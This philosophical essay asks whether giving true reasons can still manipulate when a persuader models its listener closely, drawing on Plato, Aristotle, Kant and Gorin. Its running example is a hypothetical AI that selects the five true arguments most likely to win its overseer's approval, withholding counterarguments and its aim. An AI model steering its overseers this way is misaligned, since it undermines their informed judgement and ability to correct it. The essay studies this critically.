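# Whether giving true reasons stays legitimate when the persuader understands the listener far better

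## What is the puzzle, and what do its terms mean?

Rational persuasion means intentionally changing someone's attitude only by giving reasons, which the person recognises and acts on. Philosophers usually treat it as the respectful way to change a mind, and contrast it with force, bribery and manipulation. The contrast is harder to apply when the persuader, human or AI, knows the listener well enough to predict which true reasons will succeed, and picks them because they will.

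Suppose a hospital is considering a proposal to replace the software its doctors use to order drugs. An AI system drafted the proposal and has the goal of getting it approved. The decision belongs to one reviewer, who is an overseer, a person whose job is to check, approve or correct what an AI system does. The system has twenty true and relevant considerations, ten for the proposal and ten against. It also has a listener model, which is information about what this reviewer believes and values and how the reviewer will respond to an argument. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten arguments in favour, and the system can estimate how likely each set is to persuade the reviewer. One set is almost certain to succeed. The system presents that set, and the reviewer reads the arguments, thinks them over, finds them good and approves the proposal.

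The system said nothing false, and nobody threatened, rushed or flattered the reviewer. Yet the system could predict the verdict before the reviewer had read anything, and it would have given a different reviewer a different set of five reasons. It seems to have been both reasoning with the reviewer and steering them.

### Kinds of influence

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the political scientist Robert Dahl's definition of power: A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. On that definition, physical force, coercion, manipulation and rational persuasion are all forms of power, but they work differently. Force and incentives change the reviewer's situation. For example, the system could threaten to release embarrassing emails or arrange a bonus for a quick approval. Rational persuasion points out reasons that already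 exist, without changing the situation.

A working definition of manipulation is influence that is neither force nor plain reason-giving and that people usually find objectionable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives an example from an early study of medical consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor can convince a patient that a drug is necessary, or coerce the patient into taking it. The doctor can also let the patient know that a refusal would upset the doctor, and the patient may then give in out of intimidation without being convinced. Faden, Beauchamp and King count such in-between cases as manipulation.

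Philosophers disagree about what the in-between cases share. Some say that manipulation bypasses the target's reason, some that it tricks the target into a faulty belief or emotion, and some that it applies pressure short of coercion. Others combine these accounts, and a few have given up on a definition. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the first chapter of Shlomo Cohen's book on manipulation, reviews the failed attempts and raises the suspicion that no definition will work. The word is also used for influence that has little to do with anyone's reasoning. In a case Noggle retells, a psychiatric clinic turns a man away, and he climbs a water tower so that the police will bring him back and the clinic will have to admit him. He manipulates the clinic by changing its circumstances. The drug-software reviewer's options never change, so only influence on the reviewer's mind matters here.

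*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines the terms a little differently. It treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion that deliberately circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion supplies relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, leaves room for reflection, and has transparent goals. If the reviewer does not know that the system is seeking approval, the system fails the transparency requirement, however good its five arguments are.

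Their experiments also show how hard it is to keep the categories apart when real people are involved. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, a model argued for one side of a question in public policy, finance or health. In one condition, the model was given a covert goal but told not to invent misinformation or deceive, which is close to the reviewer's case. Akbulut and colleagues call the resulting change in beliefs and behaviour "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulation, because persuasive and manipulative cues may both have contributed to it. An earlier paper, *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), says the distinction is important in theory but "hard to sustain in practice", since many conversations contain both persuasion and manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that manipulative outputs are hard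 to define, which makes it difficult to monitor AI systems for them, and that measures against manipulation will probably also limit useful applications in education and commerce.

### The bypassing view

The bypassing view tries to explain what is special about reasons by claiming that manipulation always goes around or impairs the listener's rational capacities. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, calls this the dominant view in the philosophical literature but argues against it. Gorin defines rational capacities as the abilities to revise beliefs in line with basic logic, to evaluate options against one's beliefs, values and preferences, to adjust all of these in light of new information, and to act on the resulting judgment.

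Gorin's examples show the difference between the two halves of the view, going around the capacities and impairing them. Going around them means not engaging them at all. In a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, a dean wants a professor to work harder and hires psychologists who brainwash her into doing so; her own deliberation plays no part. Impairing the capacities is more ordinary. Two people are on their way to a play, and one, who would rather miss it, stirs up the other's compulsion to check the stove, so they turn back. The victim had decided to go to the theatre and still has reason to, but can no longer act on that judgment.

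Cases like these make the view plausible, and Gorin thinks a line of moral reasoning supports it too. The reasoning is that manipulation is wrong, or at least suspect, while rational persuasion is harmless or even admirable, so neither can be an instance of the other. Since rational persuasion consists in engaging someone's rational capacities, the fault in manipulation must be that it avoids or damages them.

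The view that giving true reasons is legitimate assumes that reasons can change a mind only through the listener's judgment. Before an argument moves the reviewer, the reviewer has to understand it, accept its premises, see that it bears on the decision and weigh it against whatever else the reviewer knows, and the argument can fail at any of these steps. Hypnosis, at least as popularly imagined, requires none of them. A persuader who offers only reasons therefore seems to leave the listener free to reject them. Akbulut and colleagues include this in their definition of rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence withstands the target's rational scrutiny. People usually conclude at once that if listeners can still make up their own minds, the persuader has respected their autonomy and done nothing wrong.

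The reviewer could veto any of the five arguments. But the system had good reason to expect that the reviewer wouldn't, and the reviewer could not veto the fifteen considerations they never saw. People disagree about whether either of these facts matters.

Gorin rejects the bypassing view, that manipulation works by bypassing reason, because in some cases a person seems to manipulate others using only good arguments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a separate objection, that the view has trouble classifying even everyday manipulation. If "bypassing" is meant literally, the view excludes nagging and guilt trips, which people notice and think about. If the word instead covers any non-rational influence, the view counts dressing smartly for an interview as manipulation.

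### Four conditions for rational persuasion

To ask whether rational persuasion can go wrong, one needs an account of it that does not assume the answer. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, offer one. A persuader, A, rationally persuades a listener, B, to adopt an attitude if:

1. A brings B to adopt the attitude;
2. A does this only by giving B reasons for it;
3. B adopts it because B recognises at least some of those reasons;
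4. A intends all of the above.

Anything that meets all four conditions counts as rational persuasion. Mitchell and Douglas suspect that the conditions are also necessary, but do not rely on this. They want only the cases that even someone with a different theory would accept as rational persuasion.

The second condition excludes hypnosis and direct stimulation of the brain. It also excludes threats and bribes, even though a bribe in a sense gives a person a reason. Mitchell and Douglas answer that the briber creates a new practical reason for the attitude, while the rational persuader presents reasons without creating incentives. They define a reason as a fact that really counts in favour of the attitude, so a falsehood does not qualify however convincing it is. They also count only reasons that are stated explicitly. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, finds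 this too narrow, since a film of a factory farm with hardly any narration can surely give its viewers reasons. The dispute does not affect the reviewer's case, because the system states all five arguments explicitly.

The third condition rules out accidental changes of mind. Mitchell and Douglas imagine a caller who urges someone to buy a new phone because the old one is insecure. The listener does not care about privacy, but she notices during the call how poor the sound is and decides to replace the phone because of that. The caller gave reasons and the listener changed her mind rationally, but not because of those reasons. The fourth condition separates persuading someone from merely happening to say something that persuades them.

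The reviewer's case meets the first three conditions. The reviewer comes to believe that the hospital should adopt the software, and the system brought this about. It did so by stating five facts that each count in favour of adoption, even if better reasons count against it. The reviewer approved because of those facts. Whether the case meets the fourth condition is less certain, because it is unclear whether software intends anything. Philosophers' proposals range from dropping the requirement of intent to tracing the intent back to the designer. But a human lobbyist with the same twenty considerations and the same predictions would plainly meet the condition, and the puzzle would be no easier.

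Mitchell and Douglas would say the second condition is met even though the system used its predictions as well as its reasons, because they hold that a message carefully matched to its audience for maximum impact fits their account. They also argue that such matching can wrong the audience. McKenna, who works with the same four conditions, similarly allows that a speaker who presents a highly selective subset of the facts may be persuading rationally and manipulating at once. So the case counts as rational persuasion, but whether anything is wrong with it remains open.

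### What the persuader knows and what it does

Epistemic asymmetry, in which one party knows much more than the other, can concern the subject under discussion or the other party. The system in the reviewer's case has both kinds of knowledge, so how much it knows may not fully explain what troubles people about the case.

The system has the first kind of advantage if it knows more than the reviewer about drug-ordering software. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) describes an extreme form, in which an AI agent draws on a nearly unlimited pool of information and cherry-picks points that a person could not check during the conversation. The second kind of advantage is the listener model. Either can exist without the other. A specialist meeting a patient for the first time knows the disease but hardly anything about the patient, while the patient's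 sister may know the patient well but hardly anything about the disease.

What the persuader does with either kind of knowledge depends on its aim and on its selection rule, which is how it chooses among the available true arguments. Two quantities can guide that choice. Evidential weight is how strongly an argument supports its conclusion, whoever hears it. Predicted effect is how likely the persuader thinks the argument is to change this listener's mind. Suppose the best argument for the new software is that it would prevent many dosing errors, but the reviewer has seen such forecasts fail and discounts them. The supplier's record of few outages matters less, but this reviewer once worked through a bad outage and will give that record great importance. A system that selects by evidential weight would lead with the dosing errors, while one that selects by predicted effect would lead with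 the outage record.

These elements can occur separately, as variations on the example show. A system could have the same listener model but select the five weightiest arguments, whichever side they support, and use the model only to explain them in terms the reviewer will follow. This is still tailoring, which covers both the choice of arguments for a particular listener and their wording. Another system could have no model of this reviewer and select whatever has worked on reviewers in general. It would have the same aim as in the original case and would still ignore the weight of the arguments, but it would be less accurate. A third system could disclose all twenty considerations but order them by predicted effect, so it would still select what comes first.

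Knowledge of the listener can even count in a persuader's favour. Mitchell and Douglas think a close friend may offer unsolicited advice on a deeply personal decision where a near-stranger should not, partly because the friend is likely to know what the person values, and perhaps also which mistakes the person tends to make. This knowledge is an informal listener model. The friend is also likely to have the person's interests at heart, so the friend and the near-stranger differ in aim as well as knowledge.

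In real cases, a persuader's better understanding of the listener tends to come with other features that could make the persuasion wrong. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna, who is discussing abortion with Bob and sincerely believes her own position. She knows facts about fetal development that Bob would take as evidence against it. She thinks he would be mistaken to do so, and doesn't mention them. Breakey judges that Anna manipulates Bob, and describes her as "keenly anticipating his likely reasoning". But Anna also wants to win Bob over, and she deliberately withholds evidence. If she has wronged Bob, we need further argument to say which of these features is responsible. One test is to imagine her withholding the same facts on a vague hunch about Bob, and then to imagine her understanding him perfectly and telling him everything.

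### Wrong, but how wrong?

Much of the literature asks whether an influence is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning wrong unless a stronger moral reason justifies it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Someone who thinks manipulation is absolutely wrong must condemn the interrogator, whatever the consequences. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, the lives at stake can outweigh the wrong, but the wrong still counts, so an honest method that worked equally well would have been better. On a third view, manipulation is only presumptively (*prima facie*) wrong, so in some cases it is not wrong at all and needs no justification, as seems true of misdirection in a game.

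In the hospital case, suppose the new software really would save lives, and the reviewer would have rejected it if shown all twenty considerations. Someone could then hold that the system acted *pro tanto* wrongly in showing only five, but was justified overall. That person would also have to say that the system should have shown the full list if it would have persuaded the reviewer just as well.

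## How did Plato and Aristotle justify fitting a speech to its hearer?

Persuaders studied their listeners long before software could do it for them. In Athens in the fifth and fourth centuries BC, large citizen juries decided lawsuits and an open assembly decided policy, both after listening to speeches, and professional teachers charged for lessons in winning them over. Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue that W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1925, contains the classic attack on those teachers. (Numbers such as 454e refer to the standard page divisions of the Greek text, which are the same in every edition.)

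### Rhetoric as flattery

In the dialogue, Socrates questions Gorgias, a famous teacher who defines rhetoric as the ability to persuade juries, councils and assemblies (452e). They agree that persuasion can give people either knowledge or only belief, and that rhetoric gives only belief, because nobody could teach a large crowd about right and wrong in the short time available (454e–455a). Gorgias sees no harm in this. He says he often visited patients with his brother or other doctors and, although he didn't know how to treat the patients himself, persuaded them to accept medicine or surgery after the doctor had failed to (456b).

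The patients presumably benefited. But Gorgias also boasts that he could beat a doctor in a contest for a post as physician, and Socrates points out that this makes a speaker who knows nothing about medicine more convincing to an ignorant audience than one who does (459a–c). Socrates then calls rhetoric a knack rather than an art, and a branch of flattery, like cookery (462c–463b). He says that if a cook and a doctor competed before a jury of children over which foods are wholesome, the doctor would starve (464d–e). The cook aims at pleasure instead of health, and cannot explain why the dishes affect people as they do (465a).

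Part of this charge fits the system that is trying to get the hospital reviewer to approve new drug-ordering software. Its five arguments are true and relevant, so they are better than what the cook serves. But it chose them for how well the reviewer would receive them, and the reviewer approves without knowing whether the software is better on balance, which is close to what Socrates means by belief without knowledge. A system that merely repeated what had worked on earlier reviewers, without knowing why it worked, would also be open to the charge of having only a knack.

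In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates leaves room for a better kind of rhetoric, which tries to make citizens' souls as good as possible and says what is best whether or not the audience enjoys it (503a–b). He adds that nobody has ever seen it. He later calls it the "genuine art of rhetoric" (517a) and says that even the admired statesmen of the past did not practise it.

### What the speaker must know

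Plato's *Phaedrus* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1914) gives the fullest description of an art of fitting a speech to its hearer. In it, Socrates talks to Phaedrus, a young man who loves speeches and has heard that an orator need not know what is really just, only what will seem just to the people deciding (260a).

Socrates answers by imagining that he wants to persuade Phaedrus to buy a horse and fight the invaders. Neither of them knows what a horse is, but Socrates knows that Phaedrus thinks it is the tame animal with the longest ears (260b). Socrates could then compose a fine speech on the donkey's merits in war, call the animal a horse throughout, and send his friend into battle on a donkey. He would be right about what Phaedrus believes but ignorant about horses. An orator who has studied the opinions of the crowd but cannot tell good from evil makes the same mistake with worse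 results (260c).

So the speaker must first know the truth about the subject. Socrates's argument for this is strange because it concerns deception. People are easiest to mislead when two things differ only slightly, so a speaker who wants to lead them from one thing to its opposite should go by small steps. Only someone who knows how things resemble each other can find those steps, or notice when somebody else is taking them (262a–c). Socrates adds that rhetoric has little power over words like "iron" and "silver", which everyone understands in the same way, and much more over "justice" and "goodness" (263a–b). Likewise, the choice of arguments can move the reviewer more easily on how much the failures of the supplier's software should matter to a hospital than on how many there have been.

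The truth requirement comes with a method, in which the speaker has to gather scattered cases under one definition and then divide them into kinds at their natural joints (265d–e). Later Plato has Socrates apply the same method to listeners. Socrates imagines a man who calls himself a physician because he can warm people, cool them or make them vomit. Any real doctor would ask whether he also knew whom to treat, when, and how much (268a–b). Similarly, the teachers of rhetoric know how to make a speech pitiful or brief but have no systematic way to decide who should hear which.

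A real art of speaking would therefore analyse the soul as medicine analyses the body (270b). The speaker must find out whether the soul has one form or many, count the forms, and learn what each one does and what affects it (270d). Scholars disagree about the remark in this passage that one cannot know the soul without knowing "the whole". Some take the whole to be the person's environment, others the cosmos, others the individual soul or body. Jelinek and Pappas, in *Hippocrates at Phaedrus 270c*, argue that it means soul as a general class, which the speaker then divides into kinds. On their reading, the speaker needs a good classification of people more than a complete picture of any one of them.

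Next, the speaker classifies speeches and matches them to souls, explaining why one sort of soul yields to a certain speech and another does not (271b). The cook lacked this kind of explanation. Finally, the speaker must be able to recognise a particular person they meet as a type described in the lectures (271e–272a). The theory is useless without this ability. The speaker must also know when to talk and when to keep silent.

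The hospital system easily passes Socrates' test of knowing the audience. It can tell which arguments will move this reviewer, and the reviewer's past experience explains why. It also keeps silent at the right moments, if those are the moments when silence helps its case. Socrates does not say whether a skilled speaker may use silence to conceal a strong objection.

### Is it the knowledge or the aim that makes this art safe?

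Socrates has just argued that the person who knows the truth makes the best deceiver, so a speaker's knowledge of the truth cannot protect the listener. He gave two speeches earlier in the dialogue, one against love and one in praise of it, and he now cites them as examples of how someone who knows the truth can playfully lead hearers on (262d). An editor's introduction to Plato's *Phaedrus* describes the second speech as shaped by a wish to turn Phaedrus from his indiscriminate love of rhetoric towards philosophy. If so, Socrates tailored the speech to Phaedrus, using myths he would not have defended as literal truth.

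The comparison with medicine seems to give speakers a good aim, since doctors try to make people healthy, but the same knowledge of drugs could be used to poison them. Socrates says that the art of speaking gives the soul "the desired belief and virtue" (270b), and a speaker could want to produce the belief without caring about the virtue.

Socrates addresses the aim of speaking directly when he answers Tisias, an early teacher who held that a speaker should follow what is likely and forget what is true. In one of Tisias's cases, a weak but brave man beats and robs a strong coward. Tisias says neither should tell the truth in court. The coward should claim that there was more than one attacker, and the weak man should prove that they were alone and ask how someone his size could have attacked someone so big (273b–c). Socrates replies that the person who knows the truth is also best at finding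 what resembles it, so even Tisias would do better to study philosophy. But he adds that the study is so long and hard that a sensible person would undertake it only to speak and act in ways that please the gods (273e–274a).

That reply gives the speaker a reason to have a good aim but does not show that the art requires one. Socrates concedes as much when he tells Tisias that his ends, too, "will be best gained in this way". In the *Gorgias*, Socrates argues that whoever has really learned what is just will be just (460b–c). If that were true, anyone with full knowledge would also have the right aim. This is hard to believe of human orators, and the hospital system does not support it either, since the system could know everything about drug-ordering software, and about what is good for hospitals, and still aim to get the proposal approved.

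In the *Phaedrus*, whether persuasion is justified depends mostly on the speaker's aim. Knowledge makes the speaker effective, so a persuader with a bad aim becomes more dangerous with each requirement it meets.

### Aristotle's study of audiences

In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle accepts much of this programme but makes it less demanding. He may once have agreed with the *Gorgias* that rhetoric is not an art. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, ancient reports credit him with the *Grullos*, a lost dialogue against the view that rhetoric is an art, though there is little evidence of what he himself thought at the time. In the *Rhetoric*, he defines rhetoric as the ability to see the available means of persuasion in any given case (1355b26). A speech can persuade by making the speaker seem credible, by putting the audience into a certain frame of mind,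 or by proving or seeming to prove the point (1356a1). All three require some understanding of the audience.

To build an argument, the speaker needs to know what the audience already believes. The typical rhetorical argument is the enthymeme, a short deduction that often leaves out a familiar premise for the hearer to supply. To show that Dorieus won a contest whose prize is a crown, a speaker need only say that he won at Olympia, because everybody knows the prize there (1357a). Similarly, the system can tell the reviewer that the supplier has had one outage in five years and rely on the reviewer to add what an outage does to a busy ward.

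Aristotle wants speakers to argue from what their hearers already believe because exact knowledge will not convince some audiences (1355a24). Dow (2024), in *Aristotle on Rhetoric and Teaching*, explains the difficulty by contrasting persuasion with teaching. A teacher starts from the first principles of a subject, which the pupil has to accept on the teacher's authority. Jurors and voters grant a speaker no such authority, so the speaker must start from premises they already hold. Dow compares a passage in Aristotle's *Topics* (101a30–34), which recommends using ordinary people's own beliefs to change their minds where they seem to be mistaken.

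That is a good reason for tailoring, but it supports a different speech from the one the system gave. A persuader trying to correct the reviewer's distrust of dosing forecasts could begin with the failures the reviewer remembers and show why the new forecast rests on better data. The system's listener model would be just as useful for that. Instead, the system chose arguments that avoided the distrust and did not try to correct it.

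Book II of Aristotle's Rhetoric covers emotion and character. To make people angry, for example, a speaker must know angry people's state of mind, whom they get angry with, and why (1378a). Aristotle then sketches types of listener. The young trust people easily because they have not often been cheated, and they prefer noble deeds to useful ones (1389a). The old have been cheated many times, so they add "perhaps" to everything and care more about what is useful (1389b). Powerful people are serious because their position gives them duties (1391a). Aristotle says everyone likes a speech that reflects their own character, and a speaker can use these sketches to compose one (1390a).

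An orator who had read Book II of Aristotle's Rhetoric might guess that an older reviewer would distrust a rosy forecast. The guess would be crude, but Aristotle thought no art could improve on it much. Medicine studies what cures a class of patients, not what will cure Socrates, and rhetoric likewise studies what seems probable to people of a given type, because individuals vary too much for systematic knowledge (1356b28). Plato's speaker gets a little closer by recognising which type of listener is present, but still knows only the type. The system, by contrast, knows about one bad outage in a particular reviewer's past. Neither philosopher sets a limit on how well a speaker may know a listener, perhaps because speakers had never known enough about their listeners to need one.

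Aristotle says that good sense, good character and goodwill make an audience trust a speaker. He adds that speakers who have the first two may still fail to recommend what they know is best, because they do not wish their hearers well (1378a). This describes the hospital system rather well if its only goal is approval. But Aristotle explains how to seem to have goodwill, and an audience can be wrong about whether a speaker has it.

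### The warped rule

Aristotle does limit what speakers may do to listeners. He writes that it is wrong to move a juror to anger, envy or pity, because doing so is like warping a carpenter's rule before using it (1354a24). He approves of the Areopagus, an Athenian court that banned irrelevant speech. Yet Book II contains detailed instructions for producing anger and pity, and readers have long wondered how to reconcile them with his objection.

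Dow's answer begins with the Greek word *pisteis*, which he translates as "proofs", meaning proper grounds for being convinced. W. Rhys Roberts translates it as "modes of persuasion", which could include anything that works. Aristotle complains that earlier handbooks dealt with irrelevant matters and so taught nothing about *pisteis*. Dow points out that irrelevant speech often persuades people, so the complaint makes sense only if *pisteis* have to be good reasons. Aristotle approves of proofs that work through the listener's emotions, so he objects to emotional appeals that have no bearing on the issue, not to emotional appeals in general.

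Dow also points out that when Aristotle compares jurors to a ruler, the speaker is in the position of the carpenter who uses it to check whether a joint is straight. If the jurors are thinking properly, a verdict in the speaker's favour confirms that the case was good. A speaker who warps their judgment may still win, but loses that confirmation. Dow admits that a follower of Gorgias, who wanted only power, could accuse Aristotle of changing the subject, and replies that Aristotle is describing the kind of rhetoric people would want in a well-run state. Dow similarly claims that Aristotle's theory of argument in conversation sets standards for favourable conditions and does not cover everything that can go right or wrong.

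The system has not warped the reviewer's judgment in Aristotle's sense. All five arguments bear on the issue, so they count as proofs even on Dow's stricter reading. But the system presented only arguments it already knew the reviewer would find convincing. The approval therefore confirms that those five arguments appeal to this reviewer, but it is weak evidence that the hospital should adopt the software. Aristotle also wants jurors to decide for themselves how important a fact is, without instruction from the parties (1354a26–31). The system follows that rule literally, never telling the reviewer that outages matter most, because it can predict that the reviewer will think so unprompted.

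In an Athenian trial, the opposing speaker could correct a one-sided selection of reasons. Aristotle's hearers decide between rival speakers (1377b), which helps explain his claim that what is true and just naturally tends to win, so that speakers are to blame when a court decides badly (1355a21). He thinks true and just things are almost always easier to prove and to believe (1355a36). Experiments could test whether truth has this advantage, but it could hardly help the reviewer, who hears nobody argue against the proposal. The reviewer is also deciding on behalf of patients and doctors. Aristotle thinks judges who decide other people's affairs are easier to win over, because people who vote on their own vital interests guard better against irrelevance (1354b–1355a).

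Aristotle says that a speaker should be able to argue both sides of a question but must not persuade people of what is wrong (1355a31), and that purpose, not ability, makes someone a sophist (1355b17). By this standard, the system's skill is not wrong in itself. If the software really is better for the hospital and the system argues for it for that reason, Aristotle would have little to object to, even though the reviewer saw five of the twenty considerations. If the system would have argued just as hard for worse software, it has a sophist's purpose. Modern philosophers have examined more closely which purposes matter.

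### Kant's objection and the defence of rhetoric

Immanuel Kant did not think a good purpose was enough to justify manipulating an audience. In section 53 of *The Critique of Judgement* (1790), he contrasts the delight of reading a beautiful poem with the discomfort of reading a great speech by a Roman advocate, a member of parliament or a preacher. Such oratory can "move men like machines" to a judgement that loses all its weight when they reflect on it calmly. Kant accepts eloquence, which he counts as fine art, but objects to the art of using people's weaknesses for one's own ends. In a footnote, he says this art deserves no respect, even when its ends really are good (translation quoted in Auerbach's blog post *Kant*).

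Lemos (2025), in *Kant on the Deceitful Art of Rhetoric*, argues that bad orators wrong their audience through a false promise. They claim to engage the audience's understanding but entertain its imagination instead, and so give less than they promised. This objection fits a rousing sermon better than five sober arguments about hospital software, because the reviewer has already reflected calmly and could do so again tomorrow with the same result. Kant's footnote raises a harder problem for the system. If the reviewer cares too much about outages because of one bad night, the system has used a weakness for its own ends, and its method would deserve no respect even if the software saved lives.

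Garsten gives grounds for doubting that the memory of that night is a weakness in *Drawing upon Judgment*, the chapter on Aristotle in *Saving Persuasion* (2006). The book defends Aristotle and Cicero against Hobbes, Rousseau and Kant, and argues that the appeals that look most dangerous, to emotion and to the commitments of particular communities, can also bring out people's capacity for good judgement. Someone who has worked through an outage may know better than any forecaster how much harm an outage does. A persuader who refused to mention outages, for fear of exploiting the memory, would be asking the reviewer to judge without that experience. But Garsten claims only that such appeals can improve judgement, and selecting them for their predicted effect does not limit a system to the ones that do.

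In a later paper, *Rhetoric and Human Separateness in Aristotle*, Garsten (2013) describes taking advice as an extension of a person's own deliberation, because the suggestions come from someone else but the listener still judges them. Garsten contrasts slavery, which erases the separateness of the two people, with friendship, which preserves it. The reviewer kept the final judgement, but the system's advice is an odd extension of the reviewer's own deliberation, because a person thinking alone does not usually pick five considerations out of twenty to make sure of reaching a particular answer.

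A hostile critic of Garsten's *Saving Persuasion*, writing in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review (2007), complains that Garsten's orators talk to citizens and seldom with them. The book's main modern example is a series of speeches by Lyndon Johnson whose audiences could only listen. Plato also disliked persuasion that leaves no room for questions. His Socrates says that written words give the same answer to every question (275d), and thinks little of recitations that sway people "without opportunity for questioning and teaching" (277e). His concern is that nobody learns much this way, but questions would also protect a listener from a persuader who selects which reasons to give. If the reviewer can ask the system for the strongest arguments against the software, and the system answers honestly, the reviewer will hear what it left out.

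## Can someone be manipulated by good arguments alone?

Defenders of the bypassing view usually say that manipulators "bypass or subvert" a listener's reason. On this view, good arguments alone can't manipulate anyone, because they neither go around reason nor impair it. Gorin thinks they can manipulate people. Gorin considers four things "bypass or subvert" could mean, and for each one describes someone who doesn't do it but still seems to be a manipulator.

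The word "seems" matters because Gorin doesn't start from a definition of manipulation, so readers have to recognise the manipulator for themselves. They may be reacting to a speaker who has a hidden aim, doesn't care what happens to the listener, or gives a false impression of themselves. If one of these explains the reaction, the same arguments from a different speaker would have been harmless.

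### Four meanings of "bypass or subvert"

Taken literally, bypassing someone's reason means not engaging it at all, as when the dean's psychologists brainwash the professor. In Gorin's counterexample, Election, a presidential candidate called Jones needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he quotes Scripture whenever he defends his platform, and some of these voters support him because they take him to be like them. They reach that false conclusion by reasoning, and Jones relies on their doing so. If he were devout, quoting Scripture would be ordinary campaigning, so the manipulation lies mainly in the false impression he gives of himself. A manipulator can therefore work through people's reasoning, but Jones doesn't do it with good arguments, since the voters have only an apparent reason to support him.

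A defender of the bypassing view can answer that Jones subverted the voters' reasoning. One way to subvert reasoning is to interfere with it directly, by putting the person in a state of mind where they cannot think or act properly. This happens to the theatregoer with the sudden compulsion to check the stove, and to the citizens in another of Gorin's examples, whose leaders use a compliant media to frighten them before pushing a "security" bill that will enrich the leaders' patrons.

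In Futile Treatment, nobody interferes in this way. Ms Jackson is ninety, probably has less than six months to live, and insists on an expensive treatment for an ailment that does not threaten her life. Her doctor thinks the treatment should go to someone who will live long enough to benefit, and he does not intend to provide it. To avoid hurting her by saying so, he tells her that 10 per cent of patients who receive the treatment do not survive. He could equally have said that 90 per cent do. She decides the treatment is too risky and "refuses" it.

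The doctor's statement is true, and he has exploited an existing flaw in Ms Jackson's thinking rather than putting her into an abnormal state of mind. People tend to respond differently to the same information when it is worded differently. This is closer to the hospital reviewer's case, but it is still not persuasion by good reasons. The two figures carry the same information, so the difference in their effect cannot come from the evidence. The doctor also lets Ms Jackson believe that the decision is hers, which would have been false even if he had given her both figures.

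To cover Futile Treatment, Gorin considers a definition based on the purpose of rational capacities. On a narrow understanding, that purpose is to help people achieve their own ends, given what they already believe and value. Ms Jackson wants every chance of better health, and the doctor's wording leads her away from it. But a doctor could use the same trick to help a severely depressed patient make a decision that fits the patient's considered judgement. Gorin counts this as manipulation too, although it serves the purpose of the patient's rational capacities. In a note, Gorin adds that it is not even *pro tanto* wrong, because the patient is not responding well to reasons and the decision is supported by good reasons from the patient's own point of view.

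Gorin's other counterexample uses arguments alone. A religious man has concluded, after long reflection, that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin, who stands to inherit his money, presents him with the strongest arguments against God's existence, intending the loss of faith to lead to his death. The man thinks the arguments over calmly, accepts them, and acts as the cousin intended. Given what he believed, nothing went wrong with his reasoning.

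This seems to be manipulation because of the cousin's aim. If a philosophy lecturer had given the man the same arguments in a seminar, with the same result, people would think it a tragedy rather than manipulation. The cousin even chooses the arguments for their strength. He does need to know what the man would conclude if he lost his faith, but a relative might easily have heard about that conviction. He doesn't need to predict which arguments against God will work best on this particular man.

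One could reply that the man's rational capacities failed him in a wider sense. Perhaps these capacities are meant to guide people towards what they have most reason to do, whether or not they recognise those reasons. The man was arguably wrong about what follows if God does not exist, and the cousin exploited that error. This reading explains the cousin case, so Gorin needs cases where the listener ends up doing what there is good reason to do.

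In Trust Me, a speaker plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and wants you to believe it. Until then, the speaker gives you sensible advice and sound arguments, makes true claims you can easily check, and criticises people who lie. Then the speaker has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. If you later found the plan in the speaker's journal, you could reasonably say the speaker had been manipulating you all along, even though the speaker had only improved your beliefs and decisions.

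Gorin argues that even your trust was well founded, since you had good evidence for it and the speaker never told the lie. That may be too generous. People who trust someone usually believe something about that person's character, including how the person would behave if a lie were useful. Here that belief was false, and the speaker used good arguments to create it.

In Global Warming, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions. She consults polling experts and adopts the most popular position on every other issue, whether or not she agrees with it. She argues for these positions persuasively, wins, and begins an aggressive climate policy that most of her voters oppose. Gorin adds that the popular positions could all be right, in which case people who voted for her platform had good reasons to.

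Again, the arguments do not seem to be at fault. Green's voters were choosing a president as well as a set of policies, and they did not know what she cared about most. If she had said at every rally that climate was her priority and that the rest of her platform came from the polls, she would probably have lost, but it would be hard to call her manipulative. She was also indifferent to whether her arguments were good. Some philosophers think this indifference is what makes influence manipulative, and Gorin's later account develops a related idea.

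Gorin concludes that people can use good reasons and sound arguments manipulatively. Trust Me and the cousin case support this well if it means only that a manipulator may need nothing else. They do not show that a good argument becomes manipulative because it works. None of the five cases depends on the persuader understanding the listener unusually well. Green needs opinion polls, Jones needs to know roughly what religious conservatives like, and Ms Jackson's doctor relies on a bias that many patients share. The plan in Trust Me would work on almost anyone who likes honest people.

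### Where is the mistake?

Gorin also uses these last two cases against a definition of manipulation from Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996). Noggle describes belief, desire and emotion as three "levers" that a manipulator tries to move away from their ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what people think they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation. For example, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Paul dislikes her, so he tries to make Peter angry with her when Peter has reason only to be sad. On this definition, someone can manipulate with true statements by drawing attention to irrelevant facts.

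In *Manipulation* (2025), Noggle looks for a feature common to all manipulation, including nagging and emotional blackmail, which often involve no trick. Noggle summarizes the answer in the 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, saying that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery gives the target a faulty belief, emotion or other state of mind. Pressure makes the target act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. Noggle acknowledges that not everyone may accept that pressure always works this way.

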